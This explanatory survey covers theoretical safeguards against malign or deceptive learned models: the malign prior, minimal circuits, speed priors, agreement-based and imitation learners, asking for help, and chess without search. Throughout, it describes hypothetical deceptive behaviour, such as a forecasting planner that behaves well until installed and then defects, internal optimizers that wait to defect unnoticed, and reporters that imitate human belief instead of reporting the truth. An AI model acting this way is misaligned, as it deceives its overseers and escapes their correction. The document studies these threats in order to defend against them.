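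In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025), previously a sceptic, came to think that the argument has no obvious logical flaw. Solomonoff induction does not assume that the predictor is a machine inside the world it predicts, so it may assign low probability to its data coming from a robot's sensors rather than a dust cloud. A universe whose inhabitants deliberately simulate decision makers would explain why the data come from sensors. But that universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly quickly and have plenty of computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care about influencing other universes. The hypothesis that the data come from such a universe also loses weight as time passes without interference. Wyeth guessed that Solomonoff induction is probably not malign in practice.

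A commenter on Wyeth's essay suggested capping both the length and the running time of the programs, which makes the method computable and keeps a similar guarantee. Another objected that the guarantee does not exclude agents, because an agent can wait any length of time before making a false prediction. The objection seems right. If the electricity company's planner made the combined predictor give the true demand a probability of one in a thousand on one day, the loss would be about 10 bits, well within the 500-bit allowance.

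One possible defence is a learner that acts only when its plausible hypotheses agree. Another is for developers to select only for computational efficiency. Christiano suspected that this would remove the trouble with Solomonoff induction, which he thought came from "too much compute".

### Can the smallest circuit contain an agent?

Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, conjectured that the smallest circuit that solves a problem contains no internal optimizer of this kind. A circuit is a network of gates without loops, and each gate computes one bit from one or two others. A program can repeat an instruction a billion times, but a circuit needs a billion copies of the gates that carry it out. A circuit's size therefore measures both the length of the computation's description and the amount of work it takes, so simulating an entire universe would require an enormous circuit.

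The intuition behind the conjecture is that the planner contains gates it doesn't need during selection. Before each forecast, it works out whether accuracy serves its goal, and during selection the answer is always yes. Suppose the planner has a million gates and uses 50,000 of them to reach this answer. Replacing those gates with a fixed "yes" leaves a circuit of 950,000 gates that forecasts just as well. The planner was therefore not the smallest circuit, and the smaller one can never decide to stop cooperating.

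To turn this into a proof, one would like a procedure that takes any circuit containing an agent and returns a smaller circuit that solves the same problem. Christiano pointed out that the agent's reasoning may be very hard to separate from the useful work. In the extreme case, someone has cryptographically obfuscated the circuit, rewriting it so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can feasibly work out how. An efficient procedure for removing the agent would have to undo the obfuscation, so none can exist if the obfuscation is secure.

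That rules out most of the obvious proofs, but it doesn't refute the conjecture. One commenter noted that a proof only has to show that a smaller circuit exists, however long it would take to find. Obfuscation also normally makes a circuit larger, so an obfuscated planner is unlikely to be the smallest circuit.

### Tasks that already contain an agent

Other commenters proposed counterexamples, including one in which a player trains a circuit to predict an opponent's moves. The opponent knows that the later games will differ from the training games, so during training it chooses strategies whose best replies leave the player open to a strong counterattack. The smallest accurate circuit has to reproduce the opponent's reasoning, so it contains an adversary. The player wins the training games but loses the later ones.

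Another task is to take a description of any computer and list the first steps it would take. If the description is of a computer that simulates a human mind, even the smallest circuit for the task would run an agent.

In both cases the agent comes from the task, not from the preference for small circuits. Christiano expected a theorem would have to exclude such problems, perhaps by requiring the problem to be "generic", but he had no precise definition of "generic" or of what it means to contain an agent. Defining an agent as more optimization than the task needs doesn't work. If the task is to predict a powerful agent whose actions include random errors, the smallest adequate circuit may leave out the errors and pursue the agent's goals more efficiently than the agent does.

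### A small circuit that learns

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a more natural way for the conjecture to fail. Suppose a circuit is given a set of labelled images and has to classify a new one, and must do this for many different sets. It could store a finished classifier for each set, or it could learn a classifier from the labelled images. If each stored classifier takes 10,000 gates and a learning procedure takes 50 million, learning uses fewer gates once there are more than 5,000 sets.

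The learning procedure must search through possible classifiers. Suppose that testing each one takes a million gates, that an adequate classifier turns up within the first 50, and that the smallest adequate one turns up only after a billion. The smallest circuit overall stops searching by the 50th, because searching further would take more gates than a smaller classifier would save. It therefore uses a classifier that is easy to find and probably has a short description. The preference for short descriptions is also what allowed agents to arise in Solomonoff induction.

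Hubinger's formal argument combines all these tasks into one. If the smallest circuit for the whole set learns a deceptive model on any of the tasks, then the smallest circuit for the combined task also learns a deceptive model. One reader observed that the proof uses no property of deception, so it would work equally well for any other behaviour. The proof only connects a question about sets of tasks with the same question about single tasks. The interesting claims are its premises that the smallest circuit for some natural set of tasks solves them by learning, and that this learning produces a deceptive model on at least one of them.

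Another reader doubted the first premise. People train image classifiers because they can't write good ones directly, the reader argued, but the smallest circuit could already contain all the right shortcuts, even if nobody knows how to find them. Hubinger answered with the task of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve. He thought that with enough possible curves, following the slope downhill would be hard to beat. In that task, a search plausibly needs a smaller circuit than stored answers do, but it is very different from a search that produces a deceptive agent.

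Christiano later called the argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to his question. He then asked whether the preference for small circuits was at fault, since the harm comes from a second search that lacks this preference. If a safe search could compete with an unsafe one, the model could use it for its own learning as well. Suppose the model predicts an event decades away, and a human has to judge the prediction before the event happens. A judge who understands the case for safe search will trust the prediction more if a safe search produced it, so training will push the model towards using safe search internally. Christiano thought it "totally unclear" whether the precaution could be passed down this way.

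In 2022 a researcher working with Hubinger looked for a preference that would automatically apply at every level. One candidate was to forbid any gate from sending its output to more than one place. The parts of such a circuit share nothing, so the smallest circuit must consist of the smallest parts. But the circuit has to recompute an intermediate result for each use. Suppose a calculation has 20 stages of 100 gates, and each stage uses the previous stage's result twice. An ordinary circuit needs 2,000 gates. Copying every shared result increases that to about 105 million, so the precaution would require a far larger circuit unless someone found a cleverer arrangement.

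### Upstream and downstream goals

Dai raised another difficulty in his comments on the conjecture. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but it gave them a taste for good food and friendship, which used to help them do so. A small circuit for the same job would probably also pursue such subgoals directly, because working everything out from the final aim takes more computation. It would then keep pursuing them in environments where they no longer served that aim.

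Christiano responded by distinguishing two kinds of internal optimizer. An upstream daemon has a goal that leads it to perform well in training. One example is the maze agent that heads for red objects because the red object in training was the door. A downstream daemon has a goal that good performance will help it achieve, and it works backwards from that goal. The planner, for example, forecasts accurately so that it will be installed and can increase gas purchases later.

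The intuition about removing needless reasoning applies only to downstream daemons. The maze agent doesn't reason about whether to cooperate, so there is no such reasoning to remove, and detecting red may well take fewer gates than recognizing a door. So even if the conjecture were true, the smallest circuit could still have the wrong goal.

Christiano thought upstream daemons were much more likely than downstream ones but easier to deal with, because developers can test a system in a wider range of situations and correct it. A downstream daemon looks for the first chance to defect without anyone noticing, so ordinary tests may never reveal it. Dai was less reassured, because a developer who finds that a system fails the wider tests may not know what to do next, and less careful competitors could take the lead in the meantime.

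### The price of preferring small circuits

Suppose the correct rule for some yes-or-no question is short to state, but applying it takes 1,000 rounds of 100 gates each, or 100,000 gates as a circuit. The developer has 20 examples, each with a 16-bit input. A circuit that stores the 20 answers needs at most 15 gates to recognize each input and 19 to combine the results, for a total of at most 319. This circuit is also faster if gates work in parallel, because its longest chain has 9 gates, while the rule has to go through 1,000 rounds.

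A developer who selects for size will therefore choose the table, or something even smaller that can still tell the 20 inputs apart, and either one can be right on the 21st input only by luck. More examples would not necessarily help. A table that shares gates efficiently can cover all 65,536 possible inputs with about 25,000 gates, so for inputs this short the rule as written is never the smallest circuit. With longer inputs, the rule would eventually be smaller than the table, but only after an enormous number of examples.

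A program can state the 100 gates once and add an instruction to repeat them 1,000 times. Suppose this takes 300 bits. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys the classical results on why short hypotheses that fit the data tend to generalize. There are fewer than 2³⁰¹ programs of up to 300 bits. A program that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs passes 2,100 random tests with probability 0.9²¹⁰⁰. Multiplying the two numbers gives a chance of about three in a million that any program this inaccurate passes every test. A developer who finds a 300-bit program that fits 2,100 random examples can therefore be confident that it is right at least 90 percent of the time on inputs of the same kind. The planner could also satisfy this guarantee, since it misbehaves only when the circumstances change.

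Practical learning relies heavily on this sort of simplicity. Christiano noted that neural networks use the same weights in many places, much as a program reuses an instruction, so he didn't think his question about minimal circuits mattered much in itself. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) connects a common training technique, which keeps a network's weights small, with a strong preference for functions that short programs can compute.

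Hubinger later gave an example from physics. A box with 100 balls has 4,950 pairs that might collide. If each ball meets only its four nearest neighbours during training, a model needs to check only 200 pairs, about a twenty-fifth as many. It fails once the balls mix. A more varied training set would fix this particular model, so data can recover part of the lost capability.

Hubinger also cited experiments with increasingly large neural networks. As the networks grew, errors on new data fell, rose to a peak near the size at which a network could only just fit its training data, then fell again. Choosing the smallest network that fits would put a developer close to that peak. But these experiments mostly made the networks wider, so Hubinger accepted that they are not evidence against limiting the number of layers, which matters more for speed when the parts of a layer work in parallel.

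The example with 20 answers proves that a preference for small circuits can ruin performance on a particular task. Good arguments and some experiments point to a loss on the tasks people want done, but no theorem shows how large that loss must be.

### Penalizing length and time together

A speed prior is a compromise that gives less weight to programs that are long or slow. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first in 2002, and Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied it along with a variant that gives a program *p* with running time *t* the weight

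2^(−|*p*|) / *t*,

where |*p*| is the program's length in bits. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit. Suppose that a program of 128 bits simulates a universe for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, while a direct forecaster has 200 bits and takes 2²⁰ steps. By length alone, the universe has 2⁷² times the weight of the forecaster. With the time penalty the weights are 2⁻²²⁸ and 2⁻²²⁰, so the forecaster has 256 times the weight of the universe. The penalty is mild, however, since running a billion times longer costs only about 30 bits. If the forecaster needed 210 bits, the universe would come out ahead again.

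Filan and his co-authors proved that if some program can compute a sequence in polynomial time, both versions of the prior predict it with a number of errors that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. For sequences with a random element, they proved a guarantee only for their own version. They also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute either version, even approximately. The proof uses Putnam's trick of always continuing a sequence with whatever the predictor considers less likely, and it needs no unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. The best algorithms they found take exponential time for Schmidhuber's version and doubly exponential time for their own. However, the algorithm for Schmidhuber's version takes only polynomial time on sequences that a program can compute in polynomial time.

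*Learning with Simulators* (2026) notes that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, it is hard to compute the length of the shortest program that produces given data within a time limit. Goldberg and colleagues add that learning requires finding such a program, which could be even harder than recognizing that one exists.

These theorems describe a real disadvantage of following a speed prior exactly, but they don't establish a practical capability gap. The unrestricted benchmark is Solomonoff induction, which is even harder to compute and which no developer can build. The useful comparison would be between ordinary neural network training and the same training with a penalty on computation, which the theorems don't cover. They also don't show that a speed prior excludes agents.

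### When the honest answer is faster

The preference for speed looks most promising for getting a model to report the information it has. Christiano, Xu and Ajeya Cotra considered an AI that predicts what cameras will show and a second program, the reporter, that answers people's questions about what is happening. An honest reporter translates the AI's conclusions into human terms. A different reporter works out what a person watching the cameras would believe and gives that as its answer. Both are right whenever the person would be, but their answers differ when someone has tampered with a camera.

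The imitating reporter has to run through a person's reasoning for each question, while the honest one can look up what the AI has already worked out. If the imitating reporter takes 10 million gates and the honest one takes one million, selecting for size favours honesty, and the restriction saves computation. But with a sufficiently advanced AI, the honest reporter could easily require more computation than the imitating one. It has to translate from the AI's model of the world, which grows as the AI becomes more capable, while the person's model stays the same size.

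Christiano and his co-authors saw some hope in the fact that neither reporter can reason perfectly with limited computation. On hard enough questions, imitating a person accurately takes a lot of computation, while the honest reporter can reuse work the model has already done. For this to matter, the training questions would have to be hard enough, and spending extra gates on honesty would have to help more than spending them on any other change to the reporter. Checking the answers for consistency might increase the computation the imitator needs, since it would have to maintain a plausible story across many questions.

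The imitator might also be able to reuse the AI's work. If the AI predicts people's behaviour by simulating what they believe, the reporter can read those beliefs off as easily as the truth. Christiano suggested penalizing the reporter for all the computation behind an answer, including the AI's. The AI's computation would then count against the honest reporter too, and a reporter might score better by ignoring the AI and building a faster model of its own.

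## Acting only when the plausible hypotheses agree

A learner that prefers short, small or fast programs picks one program, which may not be benign. It could instead keep every program that still fits the data and act only when they all agree. The electricity company, for instance, could run both the formula and the planner, and use their forecasts while they match. On the first day that the planner inflates its forecast, the two differ, and the company asks a human forecaster instead.

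The company doesn't need to know which program is the planner. If at least one of its thousand programs is benign and correct, any forecast they all share is correct, even if the other 999 are planners. The same rule would protect a user of Solomonoff induction from agents inside short programs. But a planner can still make the company ask for help by disagreeing with the other programs. These interruptions are the drawback of the restriction, and there can be a very large number of them.

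### One mistake or a million questions

Suppose a factory has 20 on-off sensors, and exactly one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations of readings means danger. The learner has one hypothesis for each combination, which predicts "yes" (danger) for that combination and "no" for all the others. It then receives the combinations one at a time.

A learner that may make mistakes can answer "no" until it is wrong. That mistake identifies the dangerous combination, so it makes at most 1. A learner that must never be wrong has to abstain on the very first combination, because one of its hypotheses predicts "yes" and the others predict "no". A person then gives it the answer, and if the answer is "no", it drops only that one hypothesis. If the dangerous combination comes last, the learner abstains 1,048,575 times before only one hypothesis remains.

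No method would do better, even with unlimited computing power, because either answer to a new combination could be wrong as long as several hypotheses remain. The gap therefore doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption. Accepting a 1 percent risk of error would reduce the number of questions by only about 1 percent in the worst case, and each additional sensor doubles that number.

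*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) named this kind of learning KWIK. A KWIK learner may answer "I don't know", and it then receives the correct answer or a noisy observation of it. All its other answers must be accurate, apart from a small allowed chance of failure. Its abstentions must also have a limit that holds for any sequence of inputs. The paper's most general method for a finite list of hypotheses is the agreement rule. Each abstention eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the limit is one less than the number of hypotheses.

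The gap also appears with ordinary rules, such as "grant the loan if conditions 2, 5 and 9 hold". With 40 possible conditions, a learner that guesses makes at most 41 mistakes, while Li and colleagues note that a KWIK learner may have to abstain on the order of a million times (2²⁰).

Other problems are much easier. Suppose the learner has to predict the total price of a shopping basket without knowing the prices of the 20 goods on sale. There are infinitely many possible price lists, but the learner needs to ask about at most 20 baskets. After that, every new basket is a combination of earlier ones, so it can calculate the price. In the factory, by contrast, a "no" eliminates only one hypothesis in a million. The number of questions therefore depends less on how many hypotheses there are than on how many each answer eliminates.

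Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, studied learners that are allowed a limited number of mistakes. In the factory, a learner allowed one mistake never needs to ask a question. This helps little if the mistake is a missed danger, or happens on the one day a planner has been waiting for.

### Imitating a person without trusting any single model

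*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applied the idea to a learner that tries to imitate a human demonstrator. People don't always do the same thing in the same situation, so each policy gives every action a probability, and one surprising action cannot rule a policy out. The learner starts with a list of policies whose prior weights add up to 1. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the learner multiplies each policy's weight by the probability the policy gave to that action, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1 again.

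At every step, the learner ranks the policies by weight. It keeps a policy if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. If α is 0.1, the third policy would need a weight of at least 0.098, so only the first two stay. If α is 0.01, all four stay.

The learner then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the remaining policies gives it. Suppose one policy turns left 70 percent of the time and right 30 percent, while another turns each way half the time. The learner turns left 50 percent of the time and right 30 percent, and it lets the demonstrator choose in the remaining 20 percent of cases.

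If a malign policy recommends an action that the demonstrator would never take, the true policy gives that action a probability of zero, and so does the learner. A malign policy can still bias the choice between actions that the demonstrator finds acceptable. If the demonstrator turns each way half the time and the malign policy always turns right, the lowest probability that either policy gives is 0 percent for left and 50 percent for right. The learner asks the demonstrator in the other half of cases, and the demonstrator splits those evenly, so the overall split is 75 percent right and 25 percent left. But the first time the demonstrator turns left, the malign policy's weight drops to zero.

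### How many questions, and how rare a disaster

Let *w* be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy. Cohen and colleagues proved that this policy stays among those kept forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*. They also proved a limit on questions. If there are *A* possible actions and the learner asks with probability *q* at a given step, the expected sum of *q*³ over all steps is at most

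*A* (24/*w* + 12) / α³.

Because this sum is finite, the learner must ask less and less often, though it may never stop entirely. With two actions, *w* = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the true policy has at least a 99 percent chance of staying among the plausible hypotheses. But the limit on the sum is then about 4.8 quadrillion, so the learner could ask at every step for that many steps without exceeding it.

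In a small simulation, the learner needed far less help than the theorem allows. It imitated a travel agency employee who picks restaurant features for three fussy clients, and it considered 531,441 policies, with α at 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. The theorem's limit would be about 10⁵⁰ requests if all the policies had equal prior weight. But this was an easy case, because each policy used fixed probabilities for each client, so none could behave well for a thousand steps and then change.

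The theorem on rare bad events is also numerically weak. Suppose the demonstrator presses a dangerous button with probability one in a million at some step. While the true policy is among those kept, the learner presses it on its own with at most that probability. It may also ask the demonstrator, who may press the button, so the total probability is at most two in a million. Such doublings can accumulate over many steps.

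Cohen and colleagues proved an upper limit on the probability that the learner causes any given event over any number of steps, provided that the world responds in the same way whether the learner or the demonstrator acts. The limit goes to zero as the demonstrator's probability of causing the event falls, but only in inverse proportion to the cube of that probability's logarithm. For extremely rare events, squaring the demonstrator's probability makes the limit about eight times smaller. With the values of *w* and α above and 1,000 steps, the theorem is informative only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability below about 10 to the power of minus seven million. For such a short run, doubling the demonstrator's probability 1,000 times gives a better limit, since that multiplies the risk by only about 10³⁰¹. Both limits are too weak for safety-critical uses such as running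 a power station, so the guarantee is useful only for events that the demonstrator would never cause.

### Setting the threshold

With a lower α, the learner keeps more policies, so it is less likely to drop the true one, but the policies disagree more. Dividing α by ten divides the permitted risk of dropping the true policy by ten and multiplies the limit on the number of questions by a thousand. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below *w*. However, nobody knows *w*, because it depends on the demonstrator's policy, which the learner is still trying to learn.

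If the weights depend on program length, as in Solomonoff induction, each extra bit in the demonstrator's description halves *w*. If α is halved too, the upper bound on the number of questions grows about 16-fold. The bound therefore grows exponentially with the length of the description, as the number of questions does in the factory. But the factory's million questions are a proven minimum, while a tighter upper bound may exist here.

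The paper suggests having the learner watch the demonstrator for a while before it starts to act. If each observation eliminated a large share of the rival policies, a short period of watching would be enough. In an unfavourable case, which the paper also describes, one rival differs from the demonstrator only at the first step, another only at the second, and so on, so each observation eliminates only one rival. A collection of planners, each waiting for a different day to deviate from the demonstrator, would have this structure.

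### The demonstrator's skill is the ceiling

Suppose a chess player would find a certain winning move once in a thousand games. As long as the true policy is among those kept, an imitator of that player will make the move on its own at most once in a thousand games, even if one of its policies identifies the move as winning. The rule that stops a malign policy from introducing new actions also stops a brilliant one from doing so. The imitator can save the demonstrator's time, and many copies could work at once, but it won't find plans that no person would have tried.

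Engineers can raise this ceiling by using a better demonstrator, such as a team of experts with plenty of time and good software. An overseer who approves actions instead of demonstrating them might also recognize better actions than they could come up with themselves. But for a fixed demonstrator, the capability gap between this system and one that may choose any action is fundamental.

### Too many hypotheses, or the wrong ones

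The agreement rule may also need far more computation than the unrestricted benchmark. The travel agency simulation could handle half a million policies because each was a combination of 12 independent features with three possible values each, so the learner had to track only 36 numbers. But running a million unrelated programs takes about a million times as much computation as running one. Cohen and colleagues can make their learner computable by considering only programs that run in linear time, but there are still far too many to run.

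A developer could replace the long list of hypotheses with a few separately trained models. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives an algorithm for this. It draws an output from a randomly chosen model and calculates each model's probability of producing that output. If the developer expects *s* of the models to be safe, the algorithm accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. After *R* rejections, it stops without returning an output.

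Suppose two of three models are safe, and the third has an even chance of writing a particular program with a hidden security flaw. Each safe model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing the same program. If the algorithm draws that program, the probability of accepting it is only about six in a million. In general, the risk of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. This bound holds even if nobody knows which models are safest or can recognize an unsafe output. That matters because some hidden messages in images and flaws in code are provably undetectable by inspection.

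The loss of capability again depends on how often the safe models agree. Ten draws all fail about once in a thousand attempts if each has a 50 percent chance of acceptance, but about 90 percent of the time if each has a 1 percent chance. Earlier experiments found that even harmless language models can overlap very little. Kalai and colleagues also accept that their method may reject a superior output that only one model could have produced. They call this inherent, since that model could be the malicious one.

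The approach assumes that at least one hypothesis is both correct and benign, and this is harder to satisfy with fewer hypotheses. For the imitator, the true policy has to be on the list. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, because no computational model will match a person exactly. They think a close enough approximation could plausibly work, but their theorems don't cover that case. If the list contains only planners with the same goal, they may agree on a harmful action, and the learner will carry it out without asking anyone.

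### Why an agent that explores alone eventually comes to harm

An imitator can wait for the demonstrator to act, but an agent that learns from its own rewards has to try actions itself. Suppose it faces two doors it can't tell apart, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. No learning method can guarantee that the agent picks the right door.

A weaker guarantee, asymptotic optimality, requires only that the agent eventually do as well as it can from wherever it has ended up, in any environment that a computer could simulate. An agent behind the wrong door meets this standard, because nothing it could do there would be better. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed that even this guarantee is dangerous if the true environment doesn't offer near-maximal rewards forever. Under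 the stronger version of the guarantee, any given event either happens or becomes permanently out of reach, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or so incapacitated that it can't destroy itself.

The proof considers an agent that stops trying some course of action after a thousand attempts. Some possible environment looks exactly like the real one so far, but in it attempt 1,001 brings maximal rewards forever. An agent with a guarantee for every environment can't ignore this possibility. The same argument applies after any number of attempts, so the agent keeps trying everything. If one course of action has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 0.004 percent.

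A designer who wants the agent to survive must therefore give up the guarantee. This loss is fundamental but perhaps not regrettable. An agent that maximizes expected reward according to its own beliefs may eventually stop exploring because the risk is no longer worthwhile. Similarly, one author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and accepted that he would never find out.

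Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves all exploration to a mentor. Mentee lets the mentor act when it expects to learn a lot from watching, and otherwise maximizes expected reward. They proved that the probability of handing over control goes to zero and that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid with permanent traps and a mentor who avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 6.7 percent of steps and earned more than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents.

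Mentee can outperform its mentor because it may choose actions that the mentor would not, but this also means it lacks the imitator's protection. Although it explores as safely as its mentor, it could, according to the paper, generalize badly and destroy itself while pursuing reward.

### When asking for help is enough

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) looked for conditions under which an agent can avoid irreparable mistakes and still become self-sufficient. At each step the agent acts or asks a mentor, and each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of surviving the whole run. They want this chance to approach the mentor's as runs get longer, while the share of steps on which the agent asks for help goes to zero.

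Their first theorem shows that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a share of steps that goes to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Suppose the possible inputs fall into 10,000 sections, each with its own correct action, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It learns nothing about at least 9,000 sections, so it guesses on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on about 450,000 of them. If each wrong action has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding one is about 1 in 77,000.

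Two assumptions together make the problem solvable. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to be learned if mistakes were harmless. A common measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class allows every pattern of answers. For rules that answer "yes" on a single interval of a line, the VC dimension is two, because no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are sufficiently spread out, but the class must satisfy a stricter condition if an adversary picks them.

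The other assumption, local generalization, is that an action the mentor took in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. The extra risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. The agent proposes an action based on a weighted vote of policies. It takes that action only if the mentor took it in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. The vote keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity test makes each one nearly harmless. Plaut and colleagues proved that, under both assumptions, the agent's added risk of catastrophe and the fraction of the time it asks both go to zero.

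The similarity test also limits what a malign policy could do if it won the vote. The planner could inflate a forecast only to a figure the human forecaster had given on a similar day.

A simple class is not enough without local generalization. Plaut and colleagues consider a mentor who takes one action inside a short hidden interval and another everywhere else, in a setting where a single wrong action is fatal. The class has a VC dimension of only two, yet in the worst case any agent whose share of questions goes to zero is almost certain to fail. This is the factory problem on a continuous line. The dangerous combination looks no different from its neighbours, so asking about them does not reveal the danger.

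*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the positive result to agents that must also earn reward in a world with irreversible changes. The agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help still goes to zero. However, the speed depends on *n*, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over *T* steps, the upper limit on the number of questions grows roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Ignoring constant factors, the share is guaranteed to fall to one in ten after 10,000 steps if *n* is 1, 10²² steps if *n* is 10, and 10²⁰² steps if *n* is 100.

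The exponential burden now depends on the number of dimensions instead of the length of a hypothesis, because the agent needs a nearby precedent wherever it might go. That is manageable if a few features capture everything relevant to safety, as the size and density of a spot on an X-ray might. Recorded examples of the mentor's past decisions could also supply many of the precedents in advance, which Plaut and colleagues expect would improve the limits significantly. But the agent must still measure similarity perfectly, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations remains a major open problem. If the measure leaves out the one feature that makes a situation dangerous, the agent will find a precedent and act without asking the mentor.

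## Playing and solving without explicit search

The agreement rule restricts when a system acts on its hypotheses' recommendations, but a developer could instead restrict how the system finds them. Christiano's benchmark uses a tree search, which might find plans that only look good. Without it, the benchmark would take whatever action its policy network proposes. Board games are a good place to measure how much removing search reduces capability, because the same network can play with or without it.

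### What the search adds

If every chess position had 30 legal moves, there would be 900 possible continuations after one move by each side and about 656 billion after four by each. No program can examine them all, so AlphaZero uses its network's policy and value estimates to guide its search, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes. In each round, the search follows promising moves to a position it has not yet examined, then uses the network's value for that position to update the scores of the moves that led there.

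Suppose the policy gives capturing a rook a probability of 70 percent and a quiet pawn move 10 percent. The first rounds of search mostly explore the capture. If they reach a position where the opponent can force checkmate, the capture's score drops sharply and later rounds shift to the pawn move. Without the search, the program would probably have taken the rook.

A network that answers in one pass cannot use more computation on harder positions, because every position goes through the same number of layers. A position enters at the first layer, each layer transforms the numbers it receives, and the last layer produces the answer.

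The boundary between searching and not searching is somewhat unclear. A program with only a value network can evaluate the position after each legal move and choose the move that scores best. This is a search one move deep, although researchers usually call it "searchless" play. The program arguably fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, since it compares possible outputs by how well they score on an objective.

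### Chess with the search switched off

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament among 11 chess programs, with 400 games per pair, and tested the programs on 10,000 puzzles. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a player with a 400-point advantage should score about 91 percent of the points. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and Stockfish is the leading conventional engine.

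| Program | How it chooses a move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy network alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Value of each legal move | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 rounds of search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela | Policy network alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | Value of each legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 rounds of search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| DeepMind's 270-million-parameter transformer | Value of each legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
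| Stockfish 16 | Search, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Adding 400 rounds of search to the policy network raises AlphaZero's rating by 693 points and Leela's by 566. More search widens the gap. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a network's rating rises from 1658 with its policy alone to 3251 with 100,000 searches per move, but the returns diminish, and the last tenfold increase in search adds only 137 points.

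These comparisons exaggerate the cost of a ban, because the developers designed the networks to work with a search. Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to play without a search. They collected positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single processor about 24 years. The transformers were trained to predict these estimates, and the largest had 270 million parameters.

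This network reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs online. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) calls such networks master-level, on the grounds that "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence.

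The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. It received only the current position, with no record of earlier moves, so when several moves all appeared certain to win, it might switch between winning plans without completing any of them. Ruoss and colleagues therefore had Stockfish choose among the five best moves when the network gave each a winning chance above 99 percent and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, so the online ratings include some help from a program that searches. The researchers also had to add a rule to stop the network from repeating positions and drawing by accident.

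In the tournament, the network finished 412 points below the version of Stockfish used to train it. Increasing its size from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, but roughly doubling it from there added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues did not know whether further growth would close the gap. They thought a network trained this way was unlikely to do much better than the engine used to train it, so its strength is limited, as the imitator's is.

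### Paying for search during training

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far extra training could replace search in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks using AlphaZero's method and varied how many positions each examined per move. On a nine-by-nine board, a network with ten times the training compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the compute during play, until the search had shrunk to a single position. If that ratio stayed constant, a network with 100 times the training compute could, without looking ahead, match one that examined 225 positions per move.

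The exchange saves compute only if the system will be used enough. Let *T* be the training compute and *P* the compute for all the games the system will ever play, both before the exchange. Afterward the total is 10*T* + *P*/15, which is less than *T* + *P* when *P* is more than about 9.6 times *T*. Jones attributed the trade-off to the fact that a search only has to improve the current decision, while training has to improve decisions across all the positions that might arise.

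By this measure, the capability lost by removing search from play looks like an engineering gap, but in both cases the developers moved the search from use into training. Jones's networks learned from games in which every move used a search of 64 positions, and DeepMind's training data came from Stockfish's searches. A network trained this way can also learn the search's faults. If the search in Christiano's benchmark found plans that fooled the people scoring them, a network trained to imitate that search would learn to propose such plans without searching.

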